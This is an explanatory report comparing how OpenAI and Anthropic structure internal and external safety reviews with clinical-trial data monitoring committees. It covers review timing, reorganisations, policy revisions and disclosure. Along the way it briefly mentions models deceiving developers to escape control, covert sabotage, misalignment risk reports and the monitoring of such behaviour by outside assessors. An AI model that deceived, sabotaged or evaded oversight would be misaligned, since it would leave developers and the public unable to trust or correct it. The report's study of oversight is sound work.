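Anthropic addresses this gap in two ways. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its next Risk Report must also review whether past decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination, so if it takes longer to decide, the deadline also moves back.

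Outside review adds further delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks after the date it assessed. During those weeks, OpenAI paused work on Astra, resumed it and released the model. A late review can still correct a company's methods, but it can't affect decisions the company has already made.

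The law now sets some dates as well. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report to the state every three months, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer can propose another reasonable schedule, so it still has some control over the date.

### OpenAI's six-monthly decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026, includes a calendar for models covered by the EU's AI Act. Once every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

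- The model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- It considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The exception for a coming release makes sense if the new model replaces the old one, because staff would otherwise spend weeks on a report that would soon be out of date. But it also lets release dates override the fixed review schedule. Customers may keep using the older model, and the framework sets no new deadline if the release is delayed.

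OpenAI must reassess a model's risk sooner, and update the report as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or further training. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated version. The fast track in the older Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group handles an urgent report, comes closest to a DMC's unscheduled meeting, but OpenAI's staff have to ask for it, while a DMC can call its own meeting.

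The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would move the main review to before training. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the process:

1. The training team writes a safety case before it starts or continues a frontier run.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws, and the training team has to answer it.
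3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they start a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The automatic pause would determine the review date, as an event count does in a trial, so executives would not choose it. It would not have helped with the June 27 alert before the Hugging Face break-in, however, because staff had answered that alert. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice.

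### Testing until the model passes

Developers also face a version of the repeated-looks problem. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time, and the developer runs the test up to five times, stopping as soon as the model passes. If the runs are independent, the model fails all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the developer wrongly clears it 41% of the time.

| Looks or runs | False positives in a trial, each look at the 5% level | Dangerous model wrongly cleared, stopping at the first pass |
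|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 19% |
| 3 | 11% | 27% |
| 4 | 13% | 34% |
| 5 | 14% | 41% |

The last column rises faster partly because its runs are fully independent, while the looks at a trial share data. Real tests of one model would not be fully independent either. If a test misses the danger because its questions are badly chosen, repeating the same questions will miss it again. If the runs were completely dependent, the error rate would stay at 10%, so the true figure would probably be between 10% and 41%. Changing the questions or instructions each time would usually push it towards 41%.

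The developer could run the test five times and still control the error rate. If it decided in advance to do all five runs and clear the model only if it passed at least three, it would wrongly clear a dangerous model less than 1% of the time. It could also stop at the first pass but make each run stricter. To hold the overall error at 10%, each run could wrongly clear the model only about 2% of the time. A stopping boundary uses the same idea.

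Retraining makes repeated tests harder to judge. A developer that finds a danger should try to fix it and test again, and the second test is then of a different model. But if the fix did nothing, the second test only gives the developer another chance to pass by luck. Blinded grading requires a complete list of runs, and a reviewer could also use that list to count the attempts.

### Why a fixed schedule is hard to keep

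Fixing the review schedule and the number of runs in advance would stop a developer from timing a review for when a model looks safest. It would also keep a launch date from cutting into the testers' time and make a skipped review visible.

Trials can keep such schedules because the drug stays the same throughout and statisticians can roughly predict when the next 40 heart attacks will occur. An AI model may change several times in a month, and a new training method can improve it suddenly without much extra computation. A review interval that works when development is slow may therefore be far too long when it speeds up.

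The tests change too. Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance in 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. A trial can count heart attacks the same way for ten years, but a developer would soon learn nothing from a 2024 test because every new model would get a perfect score.

In its 2024 draft, FDA notes that a DMC may be impractical if a trial enrols and follows its participants too quickly for ordinary committee meetings. Where oversight is still critical, FDA suggests pausing before each dose increase so that the committee has time to review the data, or using an independent monitor who can work faster. A developer could similarly pause before each large increase in training, so that reviews keep pace with the model however fast it improves.

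Such pauses put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors don't pause too. In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers share a set of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of judging when the model has reached a limit. Companies could then all use the same event to trigger a review, but OpenAI didn't specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

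## Whether the body can be dissolved or rewritten

A company that can't move the date of a review can still change the review body beforehand. It can replace a member, transfer the staff who prepare the evidence, remove a subject from the committee's remit, or rewrite the rule the committee is about to apply. A review body is permanent to the extent that the people it judges can't change its members, staff, remit or rules.

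A data monitoring committee (DMC) is permanent only in the sense that it usually lasts as long as the one trial it monitors. A sponsor can get rid of the whole committee by ending the trial, whereas an AI developer can dissolve a safety committee and keep the model.

### What a trial charter fixes

In 2005 the DAMOCLES Study Group, a team of British researchers, published a template in *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees*. It lists questions for the people setting up a trial to answer in writing, with suggested answers. The questions include who the members are, whether the committee advises or decides, who sees the results for each trial arm, and how many members make a quorum.

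Some of the suggested answers make it harder to sideline a member. If some members can't attend a meeting where the committee is considering a major recommendation, the chair should consult them afterwards. If they disagree, the whole committee should confer again. A member who misses three meetings should be replaced, which gives the sponsor a reason for removal unrelated to the member's opinions. If the committee objects to what the trial's leaders do with its advice, someone not directly involved in the trial should chair a meeting between the two groups.

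FDA wants the sponsor and the committee to agree on the charter before the first interim analysis, and both usually have to agree to later amendments. Some changes, such as adding a meeting each year, are harmless. But a committee that has seen 28 heart attacks on a diabetes drug and 12 on placebo shouldn't loosen its limits for stopping the trial. A sponsor that hasn't seen the results can propose changes more safely. Trials can therefore change their rules, as long as the people who change them don't know the results.

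Protection against removal is weaker, since even FDA's 2024 draft guidance would let a sponsor dismiss a member. The committee's confidentiality probably protects members more. Suppose its statistician wants to stop the diabetes trial and the other members outvote her. The sponsor hears only that the committee recommends continuing, so it doesn't know it has a reason to replace her. At OpenAI, the chief executive receives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and decides each year whether to reappoint its members. The published rules don't prevent the chief executive from learning that a member dissented.

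### How OpenAI rebuilt its board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) changed almost completely in its first four months. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, with nine members. Four were directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine worked for the company, and the committee's first task was to evaluate processes that several of them ran. Paul Nakasone joined in June.

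OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 16, 2024) announced a committee of four outside directors with the authority to delay a release. The committee no longer included Altman, the five other employees, or Bret Taylor, the original chair.

This made the SSC much more independent. But the board had created and replaced the first committee within 16 weeks, and no outside agreement then would have stopped it from putting the executives back. Ordinary career moves would also have disrupted the original committee. By the end of November, the head of preparedness had moved to other research, and the heads of safety systems and alignment science had left OpenAI.

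In the September announcement, OpenAI also planned an integrated safety and security framework that the SSC would approve. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes to that framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI may have meant the integrated framework to be a separate document. If it meant the Preparedness Framework, the written procedure omits the SSC's promised approval.

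### Changes to the teams behind the evidence

The SSC and the SAG judge evidence, while other teams at OpenAI do the research and run the tests. Reports that the company has "disbanded a safety team" have usually been about those other teams. The table lists the review bodies separately from the research and testing teams.

| Date | Change | Role |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left | Research on controlling AI more capable than people |
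| July 2024 | Aleksander Madry moved from head of preparedness to other research | Evidence |
| October 2024 | OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as its leader, Miles Brundage, left | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI |
| Early 2025 | Sandhini Agarwal took over leadership of the SAG | Judgment |
| February 2026 | OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness | Evidence |
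| July 2026 | OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety | Evidence |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI divided preparedness work among senior staff; whether it disbanded the team is in dispute | Evidence |

None of these changes abolished a judging body. The change at the SAG became public in April 2025, when the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Madry's successor, had stepped down as head of preparedness. OpenAI told Lovely that Agarwal was leading the SAG. OpenAI expects the SAG's chair to rotate, so a new leader isn't in itself a sign of trouble, but outsiders can't tell a routine rotation from a dismissal if the company doesn't announce or explain the change.

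The Superalignment team shows that a public promise of resources can do little to protect staff. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, but the team lasted ten months. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The reorganisation of July 2026 affected more people. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff of the change in a memo, according to a *Wired* report cited in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job now covered both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation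 under a research leader.

A good argument for the merger is that safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can correct problems early, when they are easier to fix. But the executive responsible for research progress then also influences the budgets and careers of people who may find a reason to slow it. A trial sponsor can reorganise its own safety staff in the same way, but it has less control over the independent statistical group, which often works for another organisation under contract.

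The merger also affected the head of safety, who shares oversight of the Preparedness Framework with the SAG. The framework refers to that person by role, so the company could change who held the job and whom they reported to without amending the text.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a share offering, according to the report as relayed in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson then denied the disbanding, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by August 18, when Constantin's article carried the denial.

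Both accounts describe separate senior staff leading the work on cyberattacks and on biological risks. OpenAI added that these leaders, and another for AI self-improvement, all reported to Jain. They could have been leading three parts of one team or three separate teams. The quoted denial doesn't mention a head of preparedness, although OpenAI had hired one in February. This gives some support to the *Financial Times*, but a short statement to a reporter could easily leave out a name.

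The quality of the evidence depends less on whether the team still exists than on whether anyone below the head of safety compares results across subjects. Constantin argued that no single team now did. A model might be fairly good at both cyberattacks and improving AI systems, but below the threshold for each. Separate reports on the two abilities might both be reassuring, even if the combination could be dangerous. Jain or the SAG would have to notice the combination.

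In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI gave the Preparedness team the technical work and created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to review it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says only that "our team" develops the evaluations. The SAG still has written duties, but the framework no longer guarantees it a particular team to supply the evidence, so OpenAI could change who does that work without revising the framework.

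### Anthropic's officer and its nine policies

Anthropic has publicly changed its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) once, in October 2024, when the job passed from one co-founder to another. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the RSO no protection from dismissal. Outsiders can't tell from the policy whether the chief executive could replace an RSO who refused to approve a model with someone who would. Abolishing the office would be harder, because the board must approve changes to the policy and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

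Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. It keeps a dated public list of the versions and has published marked-up copies of several revisions, which show the changes in wording. The table covers the versions before the current one, 3.4.

| Version | Date | Effect on reviewers and their duties | Other main changes |
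|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Created the RSO and required tests at least every three months | Linked levels of capability to safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Introduced formal reports on capabilities and safeguards; extended the testing interval to six months | Made the requirements more flexible |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Required Anthropic to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the one for AI research in two |
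| 2.2 | May 2025 | None | Narrowed the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Introduced Risk Reports covering all released models | Dropped the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | None | Clarified the threshold for AI research; confirmed that Anthropic could still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the LTBT request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; guaranteed it regular briefings | None |
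| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Changed the rules for updates on single models between Risk Reports | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Several of these versions helped reviewers do their work, and version 3.2 gave the trust new powers. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a revised policy on reporting violations and preventing retaliation. It gives employees more ways to report a suspected breach and lets them make informal inquiries first. This protects staff who work on a review as well as its formal members.

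A good revision can also spread to competitors. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, which the SAG now judges, parallel Anthropic's. These reports thus owe something to a revision at Anthropic.

### The framework that OpenAI didn't revise

OpenAI changed its rules far less often. It published the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said a new version would follow that year, and the second version came out on April 15. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as focusing more sharply on specific risks and giving clearer guidance on how to evaluate and govern them.

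The revision changed what the SAG had to judge. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people's beliefs, because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research and made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own. The company also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous testing of its safeguards.

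Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, noted that OpenAI had removed persuasion and an earlier limit on releases from the framework. Under the first version, OpenAI could release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower. The rating took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model could qualify if its safeguards worked well enough. Under the second version, release depends directly on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That is arguably a better test, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

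The second version still lacked safeguards for a model at the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI expected, but did not firmly promise, to update it before any model got there. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would "evolve" it. Axios reported that a rewrite was under way. But the update was not ready by September 1, when OpenAI declared Astra Critical in a post that still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI released the model two days later.

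eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) went further and reported that OpenAI considered the framework obsolete for models with autonomous hacking abilities. OpenAI's post of August 18 doesn't contain that word, and it describes the new approach as building on the framework.

The delay wasn't unusual by OpenAI's standards. About 16 months separated the first two versions of the framework, and the second was about as old when Astra reached the threshold. The company also had only a few days of test results before its August 7 announcement. But it had treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity since February, which was a warning that the next level might be near. It had also committed to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. If OpenAI did that review and changed nothing, it kept its commitment but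 missed a good opportunity to define the Critical safeguards.

In August OpenAI also changed its rules without revising the framework, announcing stricter isolation of its test systems, wider monitoring and new security requirements. It would have had to send a formal revision to the SAG for a recommendation. The announcements don't show whether it did the same with these measures, so its most important new rules may not have had that review.

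### Whether rules change because of science or because they bind

Developers argue that they have to revise their rules because nobody knew in 2023 how to test the models of 2026. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to have a safety margin, so that they would give a warning before a model with six times the effective compute became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one subject hadn't been designed to establish that margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict the margin with current methods. If the rule had stayed, staff would have had to break it or claim a precision they didn't have.

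Some critics also want the rules to change. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers already identified. A permanent list of such dangers would miss new ones. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the 2025 version clearer and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

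The critics' stronger argument is about timing. Anthropic's version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, excluded more kinds of insider from the security standard, so the company no longer had to show that it could stop a sophisticated employee from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, and stopping a skilled insider may well have been unrealistic. But Anthropic had known about the requirement for more than a year, and narrowing it so soon before it first applied gives outsiders good reason to suspect that the company couldn't meet it.

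The February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the commitment to pause, is harder to interpret. It came two weeks after Anthropic reported difficulty ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Critics would expect a company to weaken a rule just before it applies, and the timing fits that. But it also fits Anthropic learning that the threshold was badly defined, as developers do when a model gets close enough to test one.

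The direction of the changes is more informative. Developers don't appear to revise their rules only to escape them, since the revisions don't mostly loosen them. Anthropic gave its trust more power, and OpenAI imposed costly monitoring on Astra. But in the formal revisions, the clearest additions are reports, briefings and reviews, and the clearest losses are requirements that the company do something or stop doing it. A developer can find it easier to let more people examine a decision than to limit the decision itself. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from about ten revisions at two companies.

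Unlike a blinded trial sponsor, a developer's managers usually know how their newest model performs when they approve a rule change, so even if they have a sincere scientific reason for the change, they know which model it will help.

### Who outside the company can object

The SSC has the clearest outside protection, because OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. He can then object before the change takes effect, though the notice requirement alone doesn't let him veto it. The requirement protects the committee's powers more than its members, since the nonprofit's board can still choose which directors serve.

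California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its published framework every year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with that law in mind, but the detailed rules for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) are in the separate Preparedness Framework, so the company could probably rewrite the SAG's duties without having to justify the change under SB 53.

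The LTBT's own structure protects it, since trustees choose their successors. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

| Body | Who can replace its members | Who can change its rules | Outside protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC | Usually the sponsor, under the charter | Sponsor and committee together | FDA would learn of a removal and the reason, under the 2024 draft |
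| SAG | OpenAI's chief executive or a designee | The same person, after the SAG's recommendation | None known |
| SSC | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit and the company | Notice to California's attorney general, who can go to court |
| RSO | Not specified | Anthropic's board, after consulting the LTBT | None known |
| LTBT | The trustees | Usually the trustees with the board or stockholders; a supermajority of stockholders alone | None known from a regulator |

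Formal protection can still fail if a company's staff and investors side with management. In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and elected its own members, so no shareholder could remove them. On November 17 four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman had reached an agreement to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors were set to leave the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and now also serves on the SSC.

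The dispute wasn't about a particular safety evaluation, and many employees may have sincerely believed the board had made a mistake. But the directors were as legally secure as any reviewer at a developer has been since, and they lost their seats in less than a week. A duty to notify the attorney general would have made the change more visible, but it would not have kept them in office once they had agreed to leave.

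## Who outside the company learns what the reviewers found

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 gave the public almost no explanation, so few people outside OpenAI could judge whether the dismissal was justified. Reviewers who lose an argument inside a company may still affect the outcome if a regulator, a funder or the public learns what they found.

Suppose a model gives 73 useful answers out of 120 on the biology test described earlier. Most members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommend delaying the release, two disagree, and management releases the model anyway with extra safeguards. OpenAI could publish the test result and describe the safeguards without mentioning that the group recommended a delay or that two members disagreed.

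### How a trial committee's advice travels

A data monitoring committee (DMC) in an ordinary industry trial reports only to the sponsor's side, and US rules make the sponsor responsible for telling everyone else. If the DMC in the hypothetical diabetes trial reports the imbalance in heart attacks, and the sponsor concludes that the drug poses a serious new risk, the news travels like this:

1. The sponsor notifies FDA and all the investigators within 15 calendar days. For an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, it has seven days to tell FDA.
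2. The investigators report the problem to their hospitals' institutional review boards.
3. Participants hear of the risk, usually through a revised consent form.

The first step depends on the sponsor's judgment. A sponsor that attributes the imbalance to chance may conclude that it has nothing to report.

A DMC has few ways to report its findings to anyone other than the sponsor. FDA can ask to speak to the committee, and the charter can name a second recipient for its reports, often the government agency funding the trial. In multicentre trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the hospitals' review boards also get summaries of the committee's reviews. A member who wanted to warn FDA or the public in any other way would usually have to break a confidentiality agreement, so doing so is a last resort for when participants are in danger and the sponsor refuses to act.

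### The AstraZeneca letter

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced the first results of the US trial of its COVID-19 vaccine. Two-thirds of the 32,449 participants received the vaccine and the rest received a placebo. Based on 141 cases up to February 17, the company reported that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, meaning that vaccinated people fell ill at 21% of the rate in the placebo group.

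The trial's monitoring board had already seen later cases. That night it wrote to AstraZeneca and to two US government agencies that supported the trial, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The board thought the newer data put the vaccine's efficacy between 69% and 74%. It accused the company of choosing the most favourable results over the most recent and complete ones, and wrote that "decisions like this are what erode public trust in the scientific process."

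Shortly after midnight, NIAID made the complaint public. It said the board was concerned that AstraZeneca "may have included outdated information", and it urged the company to work with the board to publish accurate figures quickly. NIAID left out the board's own estimate, but *The Washington Post* obtained the letter later that day. AstraZeneca replied that it had used a cut-off date set in advance and promised an update within 48 hours.

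| Date | Source | Cases | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 22, 2021 | AstraZeneca's interim analysis | 141 | 79% |
| March 22, 2021 | The board's letter | Not public | 69% to 74% |
| March 25, 2021 | AstraZeneca's primary analysis | 190 | 76% (95% confidence interval 68% to 82%) |
| September 2021 | Article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 203 | 74% (95% confidence interval 65% to 81%) |

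AstraZeneca's two March figures imply that efficacy was only about 65% among the 49 cases added between them. Chance could explain that drop, and a vaccine that is 74% effective is nearly as useful as one that is 79% effective. Setting the cut-off date in advance was good practice, but it didn't oblige the company to publicise an old estimate when newer cases suggested a lower one.

Several European countries had suspended the vaccine earlier that month over reports of blood clots, and NIAID's public accusation, which gave no figures, may have made people trust it even less. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, blamed the company for what he called an "unforced error".

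The board wrote to the agencies it already reported to, not to the press. It reported to them because NIAID had set it up to oversee several COVID-19 vaccine trials. One of those agencies could speak publicly and had no sales to protect. If AstraZeneca alone had appointed the board, the letter would normally have gone only to the company. The case shows how much a second recipient can matter, although few sponsors face as much government involvement as a vaccine maker did in 2021.

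### What developers send to outsiders

The table treats the reviewers' recommendation and any dissent separately from the test results that outsiders receive. The entries for governments are based on California's SB 53, the European Union's code of practice and OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general.

| Recipient | Test results | Recommendation | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | System cards and, from Anthropic, Risk Reports with some passages removed | Sometimes the conclusion | Rarely |
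| EU AI Office | A detailed report on each model, with any available reports by outside evaluators | The company's reasons for accepting the risk | Not required |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of serious incidents | Not required | Not required |
| California's attorney general | Nothing routine | Nothing routine | Only if an employee reports it |
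| Government testing institutes | Results of their own tests | Not required | Not required |
| Contracted assessors | Whatever internal records the company agrees to share | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

System cards usually give the company's conclusion. In its August update on GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI reported that neither of the models it covered reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A reader learns the result but not whether anyone on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) disagreed.

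Anthropic has published more of its internal criticism at least once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, so readers could compare the report's argument with objections from inside and outside the company.

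California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must keep the unredacted text for five years.

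Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve physical injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to escape control can also qualify, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began during a test of cyberattack skills, so it isn't clear that the law required OpenAI to report it.

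Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each covered model around the time they put it on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this justification as "informed by recommendations" from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Management could therefore consider the SAG's advice, reject it, and still give the AI Office a complete justification that doesn't mention the disagreement.

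The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, ranging from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on July 20, so the deadline would have been counted from that date, despite eight weeks of earlier warning signs.

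**State attorneys general.** OpenAI's memorandum with California entitles the attorney general to information about the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but not to regular accounts of its decisions. Outsiders can check some of the memorandum's other terms, such as the requirement that the nonprofit's board have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, records that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on September 9, 2026. He was the second such director, and his appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. There is no comparable public record of when the SSC objects to a release.

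**Government institutes.** OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements to work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. An institute with that access can judge a model without relying on the company's summary, but it won't learn from its own tests whether the company's reviewers advised against release.

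### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic removes some passages from its Risk Reports before publishing them, so the public relies on outsiders who have read the full versions, as METR has several times. In early 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and then a revised version, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision (METR, 2026).

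METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more critical. It examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

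This judgment rested partly on examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its comments, and none to their conclusions. That is a good sign about this review, but veto power makes a series of favourable reviews hard to interpret, because the public might never hear of any the company blocked.

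The terms had improved by October 15, when Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and desks. According to an article on a Japanese news site, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic had no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

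METR published that conclusion freely, but not most of the reasons for it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious argument, since a method that speeds up one company's research could speed up the whole field.

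However, secrecy does more harm here than in a trial. A DMC's closed reports can be opened after the trial, whereas METR's redactions have no announced end date. Ajeya Cotra had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments whose evidence they can't see.

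Anthropic's public summary left out how close the company thought it was to its threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the rate of progress. In August it told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

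The public sentence was defensible, because 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader could easily have read it as saying that the company was well below its threshold.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could request an outside review that management would prefer not to have, but Anthropic describes this only as a power to "request" one, which leaves open whether management may refuse. Approving a reviewer also does not determine what that reviewer may publish. If the trustees obtained a critical review and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, the trustees would know far more than the public but might not be free to share what they knew.

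### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16 the company announced the first four:

- **Apollo Research** will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
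- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

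Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms of access. Transluce's staff can use at least one unreleased OpenAI model, and can read models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

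Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor reading those messages before the Hugging Face break-in might have noticed that the leaders handling the response had not heard about the models' message board. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

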